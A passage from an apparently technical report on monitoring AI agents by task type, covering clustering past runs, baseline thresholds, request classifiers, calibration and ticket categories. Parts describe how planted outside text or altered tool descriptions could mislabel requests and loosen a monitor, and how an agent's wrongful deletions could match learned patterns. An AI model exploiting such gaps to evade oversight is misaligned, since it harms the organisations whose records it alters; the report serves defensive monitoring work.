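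### Merging and splitting by effect

The last step turns clusters of similar requests into task types. For each cluster, the organisation needs to know how many records past runs changed or deleted, what they sent and to whom, and whether they moved money. If the log contains only tool calls, the organisation can approximate these effects with RATION's method, in which a language model reads each tool's description and labels the tool "read", "write" or "execute", where "execute" means that the tool contacts an outside party.

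The thousand past runs from the customer records example might have produced six clusters:

| Cluster | Past runs | Records changed or deleted, 95th percentile | Deletions | Task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find customers with missing details | 420 | 0 | None | Inspect |
| Summarise a customer's history | 280 | 0 | None | Inspect |
| Correct addresses | 130 | 10 | None | Update |
| Change contact preferences | 70 | 11 | None | Update |
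| Remove duplicate customers | 60 | 132 | Usual | Clean up |
| Close dead accounts | 40 | 126 | Usual | Clean up |

One way to test whether two clusters should be merged is to apply each cluster's threshold to the other's past runs. If the alerts hardly change, separate baselines add little. Correcting addresses and changing contact preferences pass this test easily. The gap between the thresholds for the two kinds of clean-up, 132 and 126, is larger but could easily be chance, because only three runs lie above 132 in one cluster and two above 126 in the other.

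Clusters that differ in the kind of effect should stay separate even if the counts match. If the company later lets the agent email customers about price changes, those runs will alter no records, just like "inspect" runs. Merging the two clusters would make an email to 500 customers a normal result of a request to look something up.

Sometimes the effects show that a cluster needs dividing. If most runs in a cluster changed nothing and a tenth of them deleted dozens of records, the cluster probably mixes two kinds of work. Someone should read the requests behind the deletions. If they asked for deletions and the others didn't, the organisation can split the cluster by the wording of the requests. If all the requests in the cluster asked only for information, the cluster is sound and the deletions were faults. The organisation should remove those runs from the baseline and not create a new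 type for them, because a new type would treat the deletions as expected.

### Finding missing types

A list derived from a sample will have gaps, and you can't find them by reading the cluster names. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, describe a way to look for gaps using requests that weren't used to make the list. In their system, several language-model agents propose clusters from samples of the texts, and another merges the proposals. An auditing agent then assigns each of a set of fresh texts to the best cluster or to "none", and rates its confidence from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit).

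One of their test collections, Banking77, contains 3,080 questions that customers sent to an online bank. The first list had clusters for forgotten PINs, PINs blocked by wrong attempts, and setting up a PIN on a new card, but none for changing a working PIN. The auditing agent put texts such as "I would like to change my card PIN" in the nearest cluster with a confidence of only 2 or 3, and noted the missing cluster. Another agent searched the whole collection and found 40 texts with this need, so the system added a cluster. In later audits, all 14 texts about changing a PIN went there with a confidence of 5. The final cluster held 34 of the 40 texts that belonged there according to the human labels, and no others.

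An organisation can do the same by having a person or model assign a few hundred recent requests to types. Low confidence can indicate that a type is missing from the list, even when a forced guess gives the request a label and keeps it out of the fallback type. Löwe and Silcock consider a list finished when the audit places more than 85% of texts and every cluster has an average confidence of at least 4. They also require at least five audited texts per cluster.

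Some gaps of this kind don't matter for effects. Setting, resetting and changing a PIN each alter one credential on one card, so an organisation could put all three in one task type. A gap is dangerous when the nearest type permits much more than the missing one should. If a list contains "clean up" but has no type for counting duplicates without removing them, requests to count them may be classified as "clean up", which allows 150 deletions.

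The same system also made a mistake that an organisation could easily repeat. In a collection of question titles from 121 websites, it had correctly made separate clusters for three blockchain platforms. It then merged all three because two of them attracted only between one and four texts per audit. Those two clusters were real, with 19 and 15 titles in the collection, but fewer than half of those titles named the platform. A rare task type can be real even when it has too few runs to support a reliable threshold.

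Adding categories too readily to fill gaps also causes errors. On a collection with 1,000 questions that belonged to no category, one run of the system created clusters such as general knowledge and trivia, and assigned 711 of those questions to a category. Another run assigned only 109. The equivalent mistake in effect monitoring would be to keep inventing types for odd requests until the fallback type is nearly empty, even though none of the new types has enough runs for a baseline.

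These audits may not be necessary for a first draft. Löwe and Silcock measured agreement with the human labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Removing all the auditing and correction lowered the score by only 0.01 on average over seven collections, though the audits helped much more when the first draft was poor. Plain k-means on good embeddings, given the correct number of clusters, scored 0.62 on Banking77, compared with 0.73 for the full system.

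Users of the system can also state in a sentence how they want the texts grouped, for example by type of issue. An organisation could ask for groups based on what the agent would change, delete or send, though Löwe and Silcock did not test an instruction about effects. In their tests, leaving out the grouping instruction lowered agreement by 0.05 on average but improved results on two collections of user requests. They also show that one set of requests can support very different lists. The same 2,974 commands to a voice assistant have 18 categories in one collection and 60 in another, and both sets of human labels are legitimate.

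### Clustering tool inputs instead of requests

AgentGuardian also learns normal behaviour by clustering, but it clusters individual tool calls. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) record an agent's runs during a trial period in which they assume nothing goes wrong. For each tool, the system converts every call into a list of 150 numbers representing the input, the agent's stated reasoning, the result, and measurements such as the time of day and the processing time. It then clusters these lists and turns each cluster into a rule. In one example, a research agent may read only text files, from folders that match a learned pattern, between 07:33 and 20:25. The system also learns which tools may follow which.

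This approach doesn't need a list of task types, and wrong labels can't affect it. In tests on two applications, it caught 18 of 20 attempts to misuse the agent and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs.

AgentGuardian's rules describe what is normal for a tool when a particular agent uses it, regardless of what the user asked for. Abaev and colleagues write separate rules when different agents use the same tool, so that an IT support agent may read system files but a research agent may not. When one agent does all the work, the same rules cover every task. Suppose an agent that handles customer records has a deletion tool. From its clean-up runs, AgentGuardian would learn that deleting customer records after a search is normal. If a user then asks which customers have no phone number and the agent deletes 40 of them, each deletion matches the learned pattern. The system records whether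 a tool may repeat, but not how often, so only a limit such as the one on processing time might stop the run.

An organisation could combine the two kinds of clustering by learning rules for tool inputs separately for each task type. That would leave fewer runs for learning each rule, and AgentGuardian already needs a fair number. When Abaev and colleagues derived the rule for a file-writing tool from 10 trial runs, it accepted practically any text. With 60 runs, the rule became much more specific.

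### How fine the types can be

Existing lists range from a few categories per domain in RATION to 185 request clusters in the study by Shao and colleagues and nearly 20,000 task statements in the occupational database. Finer types describe the expected effects more closely, but they leave fewer past runs for setting each type's threshold.

Assume that the past runs of a type are independent of one another and that their effects follow a stable pattern. By definition, an ordinary run has a 95% chance of staying at or below the true 95th percentile, the value the organisation would find if it could observe an unlimited number of runs. The chance that all of n runs stay below it is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the largest of them exceeds it is therefore

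1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 19 runs, the chance that at least one is above the true 95th percentile is 62%. So if an organisation uses the largest of 19 runs as its threshold, as RATION does for small categories, there is a 38% chance that the threshold is lower than intended and that more than one ordinary run in 20 will raise an alert. The organisation needs 59 runs to be 95% sure that at least one is above the true percentile. For the 99th percentile, the formula is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and it needs 299 runs.

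The last column of the table shows how long it takes to collect the runs if users make a type of request twice a week.

| Past runs | Chance that the largest exceeds the true 95th percentile | Chance that it exceeds the true 99th percentile | Time at two runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5 weeks |
| 19 | 62% | 17% | 10 weeks |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 7 months |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1 year |
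| 299 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 2 years and 10 months |

For a task type that occurs twice a week, a reliable threshold at the 99th percentile requires running the same agent unchanged for nearly three years, which few organisations will do. A reliable threshold at the 95th percentile requires about seven months without changes. A new model or setting can change the agent's behaviour enough to make the old runs useless, as Yuan and colleagues found when they switched off a model's reasoning.

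The customer records example has the same weakness. Only "inspect", with 700 runs, has more than the 299 needed for the 99th percentile. With 100 clean-ups, there is only a 63% chance that the largest exceeded the true 99th percentile, so the company should treat the threshold of 150 as an estimate. If it split "clean up" back into its two clusters, the 40 runs that closed dead accounts would be too few even for the 95th percentile.

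Small samples look less bad on average, because the next ordinary run exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with a probability of 1/(n + 1), which is exactly 5% for 19 runs. But the rate varies widely between types. With 19 runs each, about one type in seven will have a threshold that more than 10% of its ordinary runs exceed. An organisation with 30 such types should expect about four of them to produce false alerts at more than twice the intended rate, and it won't know in advance which ones.

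Oddly, RATION's rule also switches from the largest value to the second largest when a type reaches its twentieth run. The threshold will usually fall, and the expected share of ordinary runs above it rises from 5% to 9.5%. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid false alerts can keep using the largest value until it has 59 runs, but a single extreme run can then set the threshold too high and lead to missed alerts.

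A lower percentile is often better for rare types. The 90th percentile needs only 29 runs to give the same 95% assurance, and a type that runs twice a week reaches that number in less than four months. One ordinary run in ten will then raise a false alert, which is only about ten false alerts a year for this type. The same percentile would be a burden for a type with a hundred runs a day, because it would produce about ten false alerts every day.

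These numbers all apply to limits on amounts. Limits on the kind of effect need much less history, because many of them follow from what the user asked for. A company doesn't need 299 runs to decide that an agent asked to look up a phone number should delete nothing. Past runs can confirm such a rule. If none of 59 runs deleted a record, the company can be 95% sure that fewer than about 5% of ordinary runs do. If none of 700 runs did, that figure falls to about 0.4%.

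An organisation can therefore separate types by the kind of effect even when some are rare. It can keep "close the accounts for the year" apart from "correct an entry", forbid the kinds of effect that each should never have, and require a person to approve the year-end closing until enough runs exist. Separating types that differ only in amount, such as small and large clean-ups, makes sense only when each has at least 59 runs, the minimum for a threshold at the 95th percentile.

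## Classifying incoming requests

Once an organisation has a list of task types, a request classifier must match each new request to one of them before the agent starts work. The four common methods are keyword rules, the nearest cluster centre, a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted language model. Each usually costs more to run than the one before, but isn't always more accurate.

The request "How many duplicates did last month's import create?", sent to the customer records agent, shows how they differ. The correct label is "inspect" because the user wants a number and no changes. But "clean up" requests, which have a much higher threshold, use much the same words. The labels and scores below for this request are illustrative, not measured.

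### Keyword rules

A program compares the request text with an ordered list of words and returns the task type for the first match, without a probability. The list might start with "delete", "remove" and "duplicate" for "clean up", then have "correct" and "change" for "update", then "which" and "how many" for "inspect", and end with the fallback type. The method takes well under a millisecond and needs no training data, and anyone can see why a request got its label.

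The sample request gets the label "clean up" because the program finds "duplicate" before it looks for "how many". Checking for the "inspect" words first would fix this request but mislabel "Remove the accounts which have had no orders since 2020". Short requests make the problem worse. Basu (2026) notes in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* that requests to personal agents often have only three to eight words, which is too few for a reliable keyword signal.

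A program can also learn how much each word matters. A method called TF-IDF gives each word w in a request the weight

weight(w) = (number of times w occurs in the request) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of past requests and n_w is the number that contain w. With 1,000 past requests, a word that occurs in 60 of them has a weight of 2.8, and a word that occurs in 900 has a weight of 0.1. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns from labelled requests how strongly each word points to each type. It adds up the evidence into a score z_t for each type t and converts the scores into probabilities:

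P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured less than 0.1 milliseconds per request for this combination. The combination can learn to give "how many" more weight than "duplicates", but it cannot use words that never occurred in the training requests.

### Nearest cluster centre

If the organisation drafted its types by clustering past requests, it already has a centre for each cluster. The classifier computes the embedding x of the new request and compares it with each centre μ, usually by cosine similarity:

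cos(x, μ) = (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

The result is 1 if x and μ point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The classifier returns the type of the closest centre, along with the similarity, which is not a probability. If a type contains several clusters, keeping a centre for each is better, because a single average may not be close to any real request. Basu puts the delay of embedding methods at about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

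The sample request might have a similarity of 0.74 to the cluster "Remove duplicate customers" and 0.61 to "Find customers with missing details", so it would again get the label "clean up". Embeddings often reflect the subject of a request more strongly than the action. In Basu's example, "check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91, while two phrasings of the same intent have only 0.65, so any similarity threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the wrong action.

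Training the embedding model on a few labelled requests can help. Basu used a method called SetFit, which moves examples of the same class closer together and examples of different classes further apart. With eight examples per class, it labelled 91.1% of requests correctly on a voice assistant benchmark with eight classes. On Basu's own collection of agent requests, which has 20 classes, accuracy was only 55.3%, rising to 62.6% with 16 examples per class.

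The lower figures are probably more relevant to effect monitoring. Basu's 20 classes group 528 narrower intents by action and target, so "find a recipe", "get directions" and "recommend a movie" belong to one class. Task types based on effects also combine requests about unrelated subjects, which makes them harder to learn from a few examples. However, Basu assigned all the labels alone, so some apparent errors may reflect disputable labels.

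### Fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing a reply. To make it a classifier, an organisation adds a final layer that scores each task type, and trains the model on labelled requests. The model takes the text of a request and converts the resulting scores into a probability for every type, using the same formula as logistic regression. Because an encoder takes account of word order, it can learn to distinguish "count the duplicates we removed" from "remove the duplicates we counted".

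Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa, a widely used encoder, took 2.4 milliseconds per request. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) found that the larger DeBERTa-v3-large took about 58 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

If the training data includes some requests to count duplicates, the sample request might get probabilities of 0.85 for "inspect", 0.14 for "clean up" and 0.01 for "update". If all the training requests about duplicates are requests to remove them, the encoder would probably classify the sample request as "clean up", perhaps with high confidence.

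An encoder also can't return a task type it wasn't trained on. Rodrigues and Vas split a benchmark's 150 intents in half, as if each half belonged to a different application, and trained RoBERTa on one half. It correctly labelled 96.8% of the requests from that half and none from the other. An organisation therefore has to label examples and retrain the encoder whenever it adds a task type.

### Prompted language model

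A general-purpose language model can choose a type from written descriptions, without labelled requests. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a typical prompt, which explains the task, lists the possible intents, defines a label for anything else, supplies the preceding conversation, specifies the output format and ends with the text to classify. If the description of "inspect" is "the agent looks up or counts records and changes nothing", the model should label the sample request correctly.

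The classifier outputs a label and, if the prompt asks for one, a stated probability. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median delay of 981 milliseconds for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, at a cost of $0.25 per 1,000 requests. This delay and cost probably matter little for effect monitoring. Basu estimates that each of an agent's own model calls takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs at least a cent, and the monitor doesn't need the label until it compares the effects with the baseline.

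A typical failure is an answer that the surrounding program can't match to a type. In Rafe and Das's tests, Qwen3.6-27B added the option's description to its name in 160 of 600 answers. Their program rejected these answers, which lowered the model's accuracy from 90.7% to 68.3%. RATION, which also chooses a category with a prompted model, retries once after an invalid answer and uses a fallback category if the retry also fails. Du and colleagues tried three models for reading requests in this way, and attack success varied by less than one percentage point.

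The names of the types can also mislead a model. Rafe and Das gave models yes-or-no questions in which each answer had a description, then swapped the words "yes" and "no" but left the descriptions in place. Every general-purpose model they tested changed at least 15% of its answers. A model might therefore assign harmless requests to a type called "maintenance" even if the type's description mentions deletion. The name should describe the effect or be neutral, such as "type 3".

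Decision models, a newer alternative, take descriptions of the options as input, as a prompted model does, but return a probability for each option without generating text. Jev, a hosted decision model, took a median of 148 milliseconds to choose among 150 intents.

### Intent extraction in CSAgent

CSAgent, the access control system that stores its policies by function and user intent, combines a prompted model with embeddings. It sends each request to both the agent and a separate extraction model. The extraction model receives the application's list of intents and selects all that fit the request. It also picks out details the policies need, such as an email recipient, and predicts a reasonable order of actions. This adds one model call per task, which runs while the agent is planning.

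Gong and colleagues expect the model to make some mistakes when selecting intents, so CSAgent corrects the model's selection using cosine similarity. When the agent proposes an action, CSAgent looks for a selected intent that belongs to the action's function. If several match, it picks the one whose description is most similar to the request. If none match, it uses a similarity threshold to decide whether the request relates to the function. A fallback intent covers the remaining cases.

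This correction starts from the action the agent has proposed, so an effect monitor should not copy it unchanged. If the agent wrongly proposed a deletion, the monitor would search for a type that includes deletion. It would be safer to compare the request with all the types before the agent acts, and to treat the classification as uncertain if the model and the embeddings disagree. The embeddings can also be wrong, as with "check email" and "send email".

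Gong and colleagues measured how well CSAgent as a whole stops unwanted actions, so it is hard to tell how much the correction contributes. They argue that a wrong intent usually causes CSAgent to block an action, because the conditions of the wrong policy won't be met. That reasoning doesn't apply to baselines, because a wrong label can raise the threshold.

### Results on intent benchmarks

Most evidence about these methods comes from intent classification, the task of working out what someone wants from a chatbot or voice assistant. CLINC150, a standard benchmark that Larson and colleagues published in 2019, has 150 intents in 10 domains, plus requests that match none of them. Banking77, the collection of online banking questions, came out in 2020 and has 77 closely related intents.

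Trained classifiers now score close to the maximum on both CLINC150 and Banking77. *DeepOpen* (2026) reports 98.02% on the CLINC150 requests that match an intent, using four encoders together, and 94.12% on Banking77 in the best of several training runs. The earlier system SPACE-3 reached 97.89% and 94.94%. These differences are too small to help much in choosing a method.

Comparing models with and without training on the task is more useful. Rafe and Das gave the same test questions to several kinds of model:

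| Classifier | Labelled training requests | CLINC150 | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | Yes | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | Yes | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | No | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| Jev, decision model | No | 91.3% | 82.1% |

DeBERTa, trained on labelled requests, beat the prompted Gemma model by only about one percentage point on CLINC150, where the intents range widely, but by 13 points on Banking77. Even logistic regression did much better than Gemma on Banking77. The task types of a single agent are more like Banking77's intents, because requests about the same records can belong to different types and the organisation decides how to separate those types.

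That advantage depends on having enough labelled requests. CLINC150 supplies about 100 training requests per intent, so an organisation with ten task types would have to label about 1,000 requests to match that. With only eight examples per intent, Basu's SetFit classifier scored 85.9% on CLINC150 and 77.9% on Banking77, lower than Gemma scored with no examples. An organisation can reasonably start with a prompted model and train an encoder once it has labelled enough requests.

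Having few task types makes the choice easier, but perhaps not by much. Gemma's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 94.2% to 99.5% when Rafe and Das offered it 5 options instead of 150. However, they chose the incorrect options at random, so most were unrelated to the request. Choosing between "inspect" and "clean up" for a question about duplicates is harder because both are related to the request.

Splitting the decision into two steps can reduce accuracy. When Jev had to choose one of the 10 domains first and then an intent within it, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 67.3%, mainly because it often chose the wrong domain. An organisation that wants to sort requests by department first should take the department from a reliable record rather than have a model guess it.

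Basu argues that consistency matters more than accuracy when the label only selects a stored plan, because similar requests still retrieve the right plan if they all get the same wrong label. A monitor can't rely on consistency alone, because a consistently wrong label still selects the wrong threshold. Consistency is still useful, so the organisation should label the past runs in its baselines with the same classifier it uses for new requests.

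### Predicting permissions instead of types

The closest test of request classifiers for agents is *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). It used each request to predict which of 15 permissions the agent would need, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, instead of predicting a task type. The aim was to withhold all other permissions before the agent started.

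The data consisted of 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. A language model had assigned the minimum permissions for each request from the company's written policy, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with them. Noyan used 500 requests for training and 100 for testing, and compared three classifiers:

- TF-IDF with logistic regression, as a simple baseline
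- RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, which took about 14 minutes to fine-tune on one graphics processor
- Claude Haiku 4.5, with descriptions of all 15 permissions and six examples in the prompt

For RoBERTa-large and Claude, the minimum probability for a permission was 0.7 in the riskiest group, 0.5 in the middle group and 0.3 in the safest. For TF-IDF, it was 0.5 in all three groups.

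| Result on 100 test requests | TF-IDF | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Macro-precision | 0.765 | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Withheld at least one needed permission | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| Granted at least one unneeded permission | 33% | 23% | 42% |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, and recall is the share of needed permissions that the classifier granted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). "Macro" means Noyan calculated the score for each permission and averaged the 15 results.

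RoBERTa-large and Claude have nearly the same macro-F1 but make different errors. Claude interrupts fewer tasks, while RoBERTa-large leaves the agent with fewer unnecessary powers. A single accuracy score would not show this difference. The kind of error matters just as much for task labels, because some mislabeled requests give a run too small an allowance and others give it too large a one.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a classifier would be fit for practical use if it withheld a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and had a macro-precision of at least 0.90. No combination of classifier and thresholds met both conditions. Raising all the thresholds to 0.8 increased RoBERTa-large's precision to 0.941, but the model then withheld a needed permission in 27% of tasks.

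A classifier that predicts permissions directly can fit an unusual task without anyone having defined a type for it. But 15 yes-or-no answers allow 32,768 combinations, and an organisation could hardly build a baseline for each, since many would have few or no past runs. Permissions, like Conseca's policies, also don't limit the total effect of a run. Because Noyan's error rates are for predicting permissions, they can't be used to estimate how often a classifier would choose the wrong task type, but they do show that requests alone often leave some doubt about what the agent will need.

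A hundred test requests can reveal only large differences. If a classifier withheld a needed permission in 21 of 100 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 30%. If it did so in 11 tasks, the range is 6% to 19%. The difference between Claude and RoBERTa-large on this measure is therefore borderline. Their difference in granting unneeded permissions, 42 tasks against 23, is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.005 gap in macro-F1 is not meaningful, as Noyan acknowledges, and a permission that only a few test tasks need can shift that average noticeably.

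More synthetic requests would narrow these ranges. But the training and test requests came from the same six departments, so the results still wouldn't show how well a classifier would handle a new department or the vaguer requests that real users write.

Noyan found that a quarter of RoBERTa-large's unneeded grants involved the permission to read a database, which covered both sensitive and ordinary data. Noyan concludes that more precise permissions would help more than a better classifier. This finding probably applies to task types too. If most labelling errors involve the same two types, an organisation should check how those types are defined before paying for a larger model.

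### Calibrating the probabilities

A classifier's probability can tell the monitor when not to trust a label, but only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that labels with a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. To check this, an organisation can sort labelled requests into groups by the probability of the chosen label and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average probability in group b − share of correct labels in group b|

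where n_b is the number of requests in group b and N is the total. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 requests have an average probability of 0.95, but only 170 of those labels (85%) are correct. This group adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the error.

Good calibration in one setting does not guarantee good calibration in another. Rafe and Das found a calibration error of 0.032 for Jev on CLINC150 but 0.251 on four social science tasks, such as judging how polite a message was. An organisation therefore has to check calibration on its own requests.

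The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Setting T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order stays the same, so scaling never changes the predicted label. The organisation chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in a set of requests it didn't use for training.

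A temperature that suits one list of types may not suit another. The developers of Kev-9B, another decision model, fitted a temperature of 2.30 on questions with few options. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, that temperature raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. If an organisation adds many types, it should fit the temperature again.

A threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones if nearly all of them have the same probability. When Rafe and Das read Gemma's probabilities directly from the model instead of prompting it to state them, Gemma gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of cases on CLINC150, although its accuracy was 94%.

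If the probabilities are usable, the organisation can choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted labels below a target. It should choose the cut-off on one set of labelled requests and check it on another. With a target of 5%, Jev could label 93% of CLINC150 requests, and 4.9% of those labels were wrong. When Rafe and Das applied a stricter procedure that guarantees the target with 90% confidence, Jev could label 53% of requests.

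Requests below the cut-off can go to a more expensive classifier. In one test, a small decision model trained on CLINC150 passed 30% of requests to Gemma. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 94.2%, matching Gemma alone at 37% of its cost. The gain equals the share of requests passed on multiplied by the difference between the two models' accuracy on those requests, about 26 percentage points in this test. If the second model misclassifies the same requests as the first, passing them on does not improve accuracy.

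### Requests that fit no type

Some requests fit none of the listed types, such as a request for the records agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The classifier has to detect these *out-of-scope* requests so that they get the fallback type. Choosing their baseline is a separate decision.

A classifier can reject any request whose highest class probability is below a cut-off, but a cut-off that keeps errors low among ordinary requests may still let many out-of-scope ones through. With the 5% error target, Jev accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% but also rejected 39% of the ordinary requests.

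Another approach is to add "none of these" to the options. Jev chose it for 58.5% of out-of-scope requests and only 0.3% of ordinary ones. Combining this option with a cut-off reduced Jev's acceptance of out-of-scope requests to 19.5%, while Jev still labelled 92.5% of ordinary requests. Qwen3.6-27B did better, choosing "none" for 88% of out-of-scope requests, but several smaller models rarely chose it, so an organisation has to test the option with the model it plans to use.

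Rodrigues and Vas compared prompted and trained classifiers on the same problem:

| Classifier | Ordinary requests labelled correctly | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 90.7% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% |

Claude recognised far more of the out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but the reported figures imply that it also wrongly rejected about 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with about 0.2% for RoBERTa. Out-of-scope requests made up 18% of the test and are probably rarer in practice, which makes wrong rejections more important. If 20 in every 1,000 requests were out of scope, Claude would catch about 17 of them and wrongly reject about 34 ordinary requests, while RoBERTa would catch about 12 and wrongly reject about 2.

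A trained encoder can be good at detecting out-of-scope requests. Rafe and Das found that the top probability from a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large was higher for a random ordinary request than for a random out-of-scope one 98.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Gemma's stated probabilities. RoBERTa's low score in the other test may be partly because Rodrigues and Vas trained it to treat "out of scope" as one more intent and applied no cut-off.

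### Which text the classifier may read

The classifier should read only the authenticated user's request and assign the label before the agent opens any outside content. If the classifier read web pages, incoming emails or shared files, text planted there could change the label and so raise the threshold. The monitor would then allow larger effects in exactly the runs where outside text had misled the agent.

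RATION and CSAgent both follow this rule, treating the user's request as trusted but not the web pages and emails the agent reads later. Noyan warns that a permission classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has tampered with the task description. All 600 of Noyan's requests were legitimate, so the test doesn't show how often tampering would have this effect.

A user's message can contain outside text, such as a pasted email or an attached document. The organisation should store this text separately from the user's instruction and classify only the instruction. When one agent hands work to another, the classifier should receive the user's original instruction rather than the first agent's summary, because the summary may include something the agent read elsewhere.

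Sometimes the instruction alone gives little information about the task, as in "Do what this email asks". On one benchmark, RATION labels requests "delegated work" when their actions appear only in outside content. The classifier can apply this label accurately without opening the email, although runs of this type will vary more than runs of most other types.

The classifier's other inputs also need protection. Du and colleagues attacked RATION with methods that adapted to its defences, and most of the successful attacks worked by altering tool descriptions. Two automated methods succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of attempts, but both rates fell to 1.2% when they restored the trusted descriptions before each run. Similarly, neither the agent nor anyone outside the organisation should be able to edit the descriptions of the task types.

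## Taking the task type from tickets and workflow records

Some runs start from a support ticket, change request, scheduled job or other record with a category field. The monitor can take the task type from that field instead of inferring it from the user's words. This takes little work, but the category may be wrong, empty or unrelated to the task's effects.

### Records that already have a category

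| Record | Who or what sets the category | What it reveals about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job, such as "nightly address check" | The person who set up the job | A great deal, if the job always sends the same request |
| Form or button, such as "Remove duplicates" | The designer of the form | A great deal, unless the form has a free-text box |
| Type declared by an orchestrating program | A developer or a language model | Depends on how the program chooses it |
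| Change request | The requester, a template or the system | Often only which approvals the change needs |
| Service-desk category | The requester or support staff | Often only the topic or the responsible team |
| Issue label in a software project | Usually the person who reported the issue | The purpose of the work, but not its size |

An orchestrating program assigns work to agents. If one part of its code always calls the agent for the same purpose, the developer can write the task type into that call. The software company Hyland offers "task agents" that suit this arrangement because they accept only structured data in a predefined format, which leaves users little room to ask for something else. Its other agents take conversational messages.

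Even when an administrator declares the list of types, a system may still infer the label for each request. In the agent platform described in TrustGraph's *Agent Task Type Configuration*, an administrator defines types such as "research" and "risk-assessment", and a language model reads each question and picks one. If that fails, the platform uses "general". These labels need the same checks as those from any other request classifier. Some declared types carry no information about the work. According to Oracle's *Configure AI Agent as Task Performer or Task Type*, when an agent performs a workflow task automatically, the task type defaults to "Agent".

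### Joining the record to the run

The safest method is to pass the record's identifier with the request. Before the agent's first action, the system that starts the run writes the identifier, the category and the time into the run's log.

The log needs its own copy of the category because someone may later edit the ticket, or the organisation may replace its ticket system. TIGTA's *Incident and Service Ticket Management Needs Improvement* (2026), an official audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, describes such a change of system. The auditors found that 1,251 of 6,632 tickets staff had closed in the old system had no resolution, and they could not determine whether anyone had recreated those 1,251 in the new one. If a run's log contains only an old ticket number, a change like this can leave the run without a category.

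When nobody has passed on an identifier, the organisation has to match records to runs using the traces the runs leave. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, linked issue reports to code by searching developers' change messages for issue numbers. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) looked for coding agents' work among 336,041 pull requests, or proposed code changes. It checked each pull request's branch name, labels and author, and then the author of each individual change. It ignored the "assignee" field because a developer may assign an agent only to review the work. Of the 115,771 pull requests it attributed to agents, 373 matched two or more agents. An agent may also submit work under the account of the user who started it, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out, so the author's name can be misleading.

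These studies matched code to issues or agents, but an organisation that matches runs to tickets will meet similar problems. Some runs will match several tickets and others none, and some work never gets a record. The Florida Auditor General, for example, found that a state department needed better controls to stop changes to its accounting software from bypassing the change process. One ticket can also lead to several runs, as when a user reopens an "update" ticket to ask for a deletion. The monitor therefore has to compare the ticket's category with the text of each new request.

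If the join fails, the monitor should treat the category as missing and use the classifier's label rather than reuse the category from the user's previous ticket. The organisation should count failed joins, because a sudden rise probably means someone has changed one of the connected systems.

### Measured error rates

The best measurements come from software projects, where developers file issues as bugs, feature requests or other types. Herzig and colleagues read 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source projects and compared each report's type with the work the issue had required. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as improvements or changes to documentation. Across all types, 42.6% of reports had the wrong type. These are minimum figures, because a second reviewer checked only the reports the first had marked as wrong.

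Later studies found similar results. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) checked 11,295 supposed bugs by hand and found that 42.3% had the wrong type in the median project. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (Asad, Yasir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model called GenTag to check more than 55,000 issues in five benchmark collections. GenTag classified between 29% and 44% of the issues labelled as bugs as something else, with an average of 34.8%. The problem persists in the two newest collections, from 2024 and 2025, which had rates of 29% and 36%. In a sample of 382 issues that Asad and colleagues labelled by hand, 120 (31%) were not bugs.

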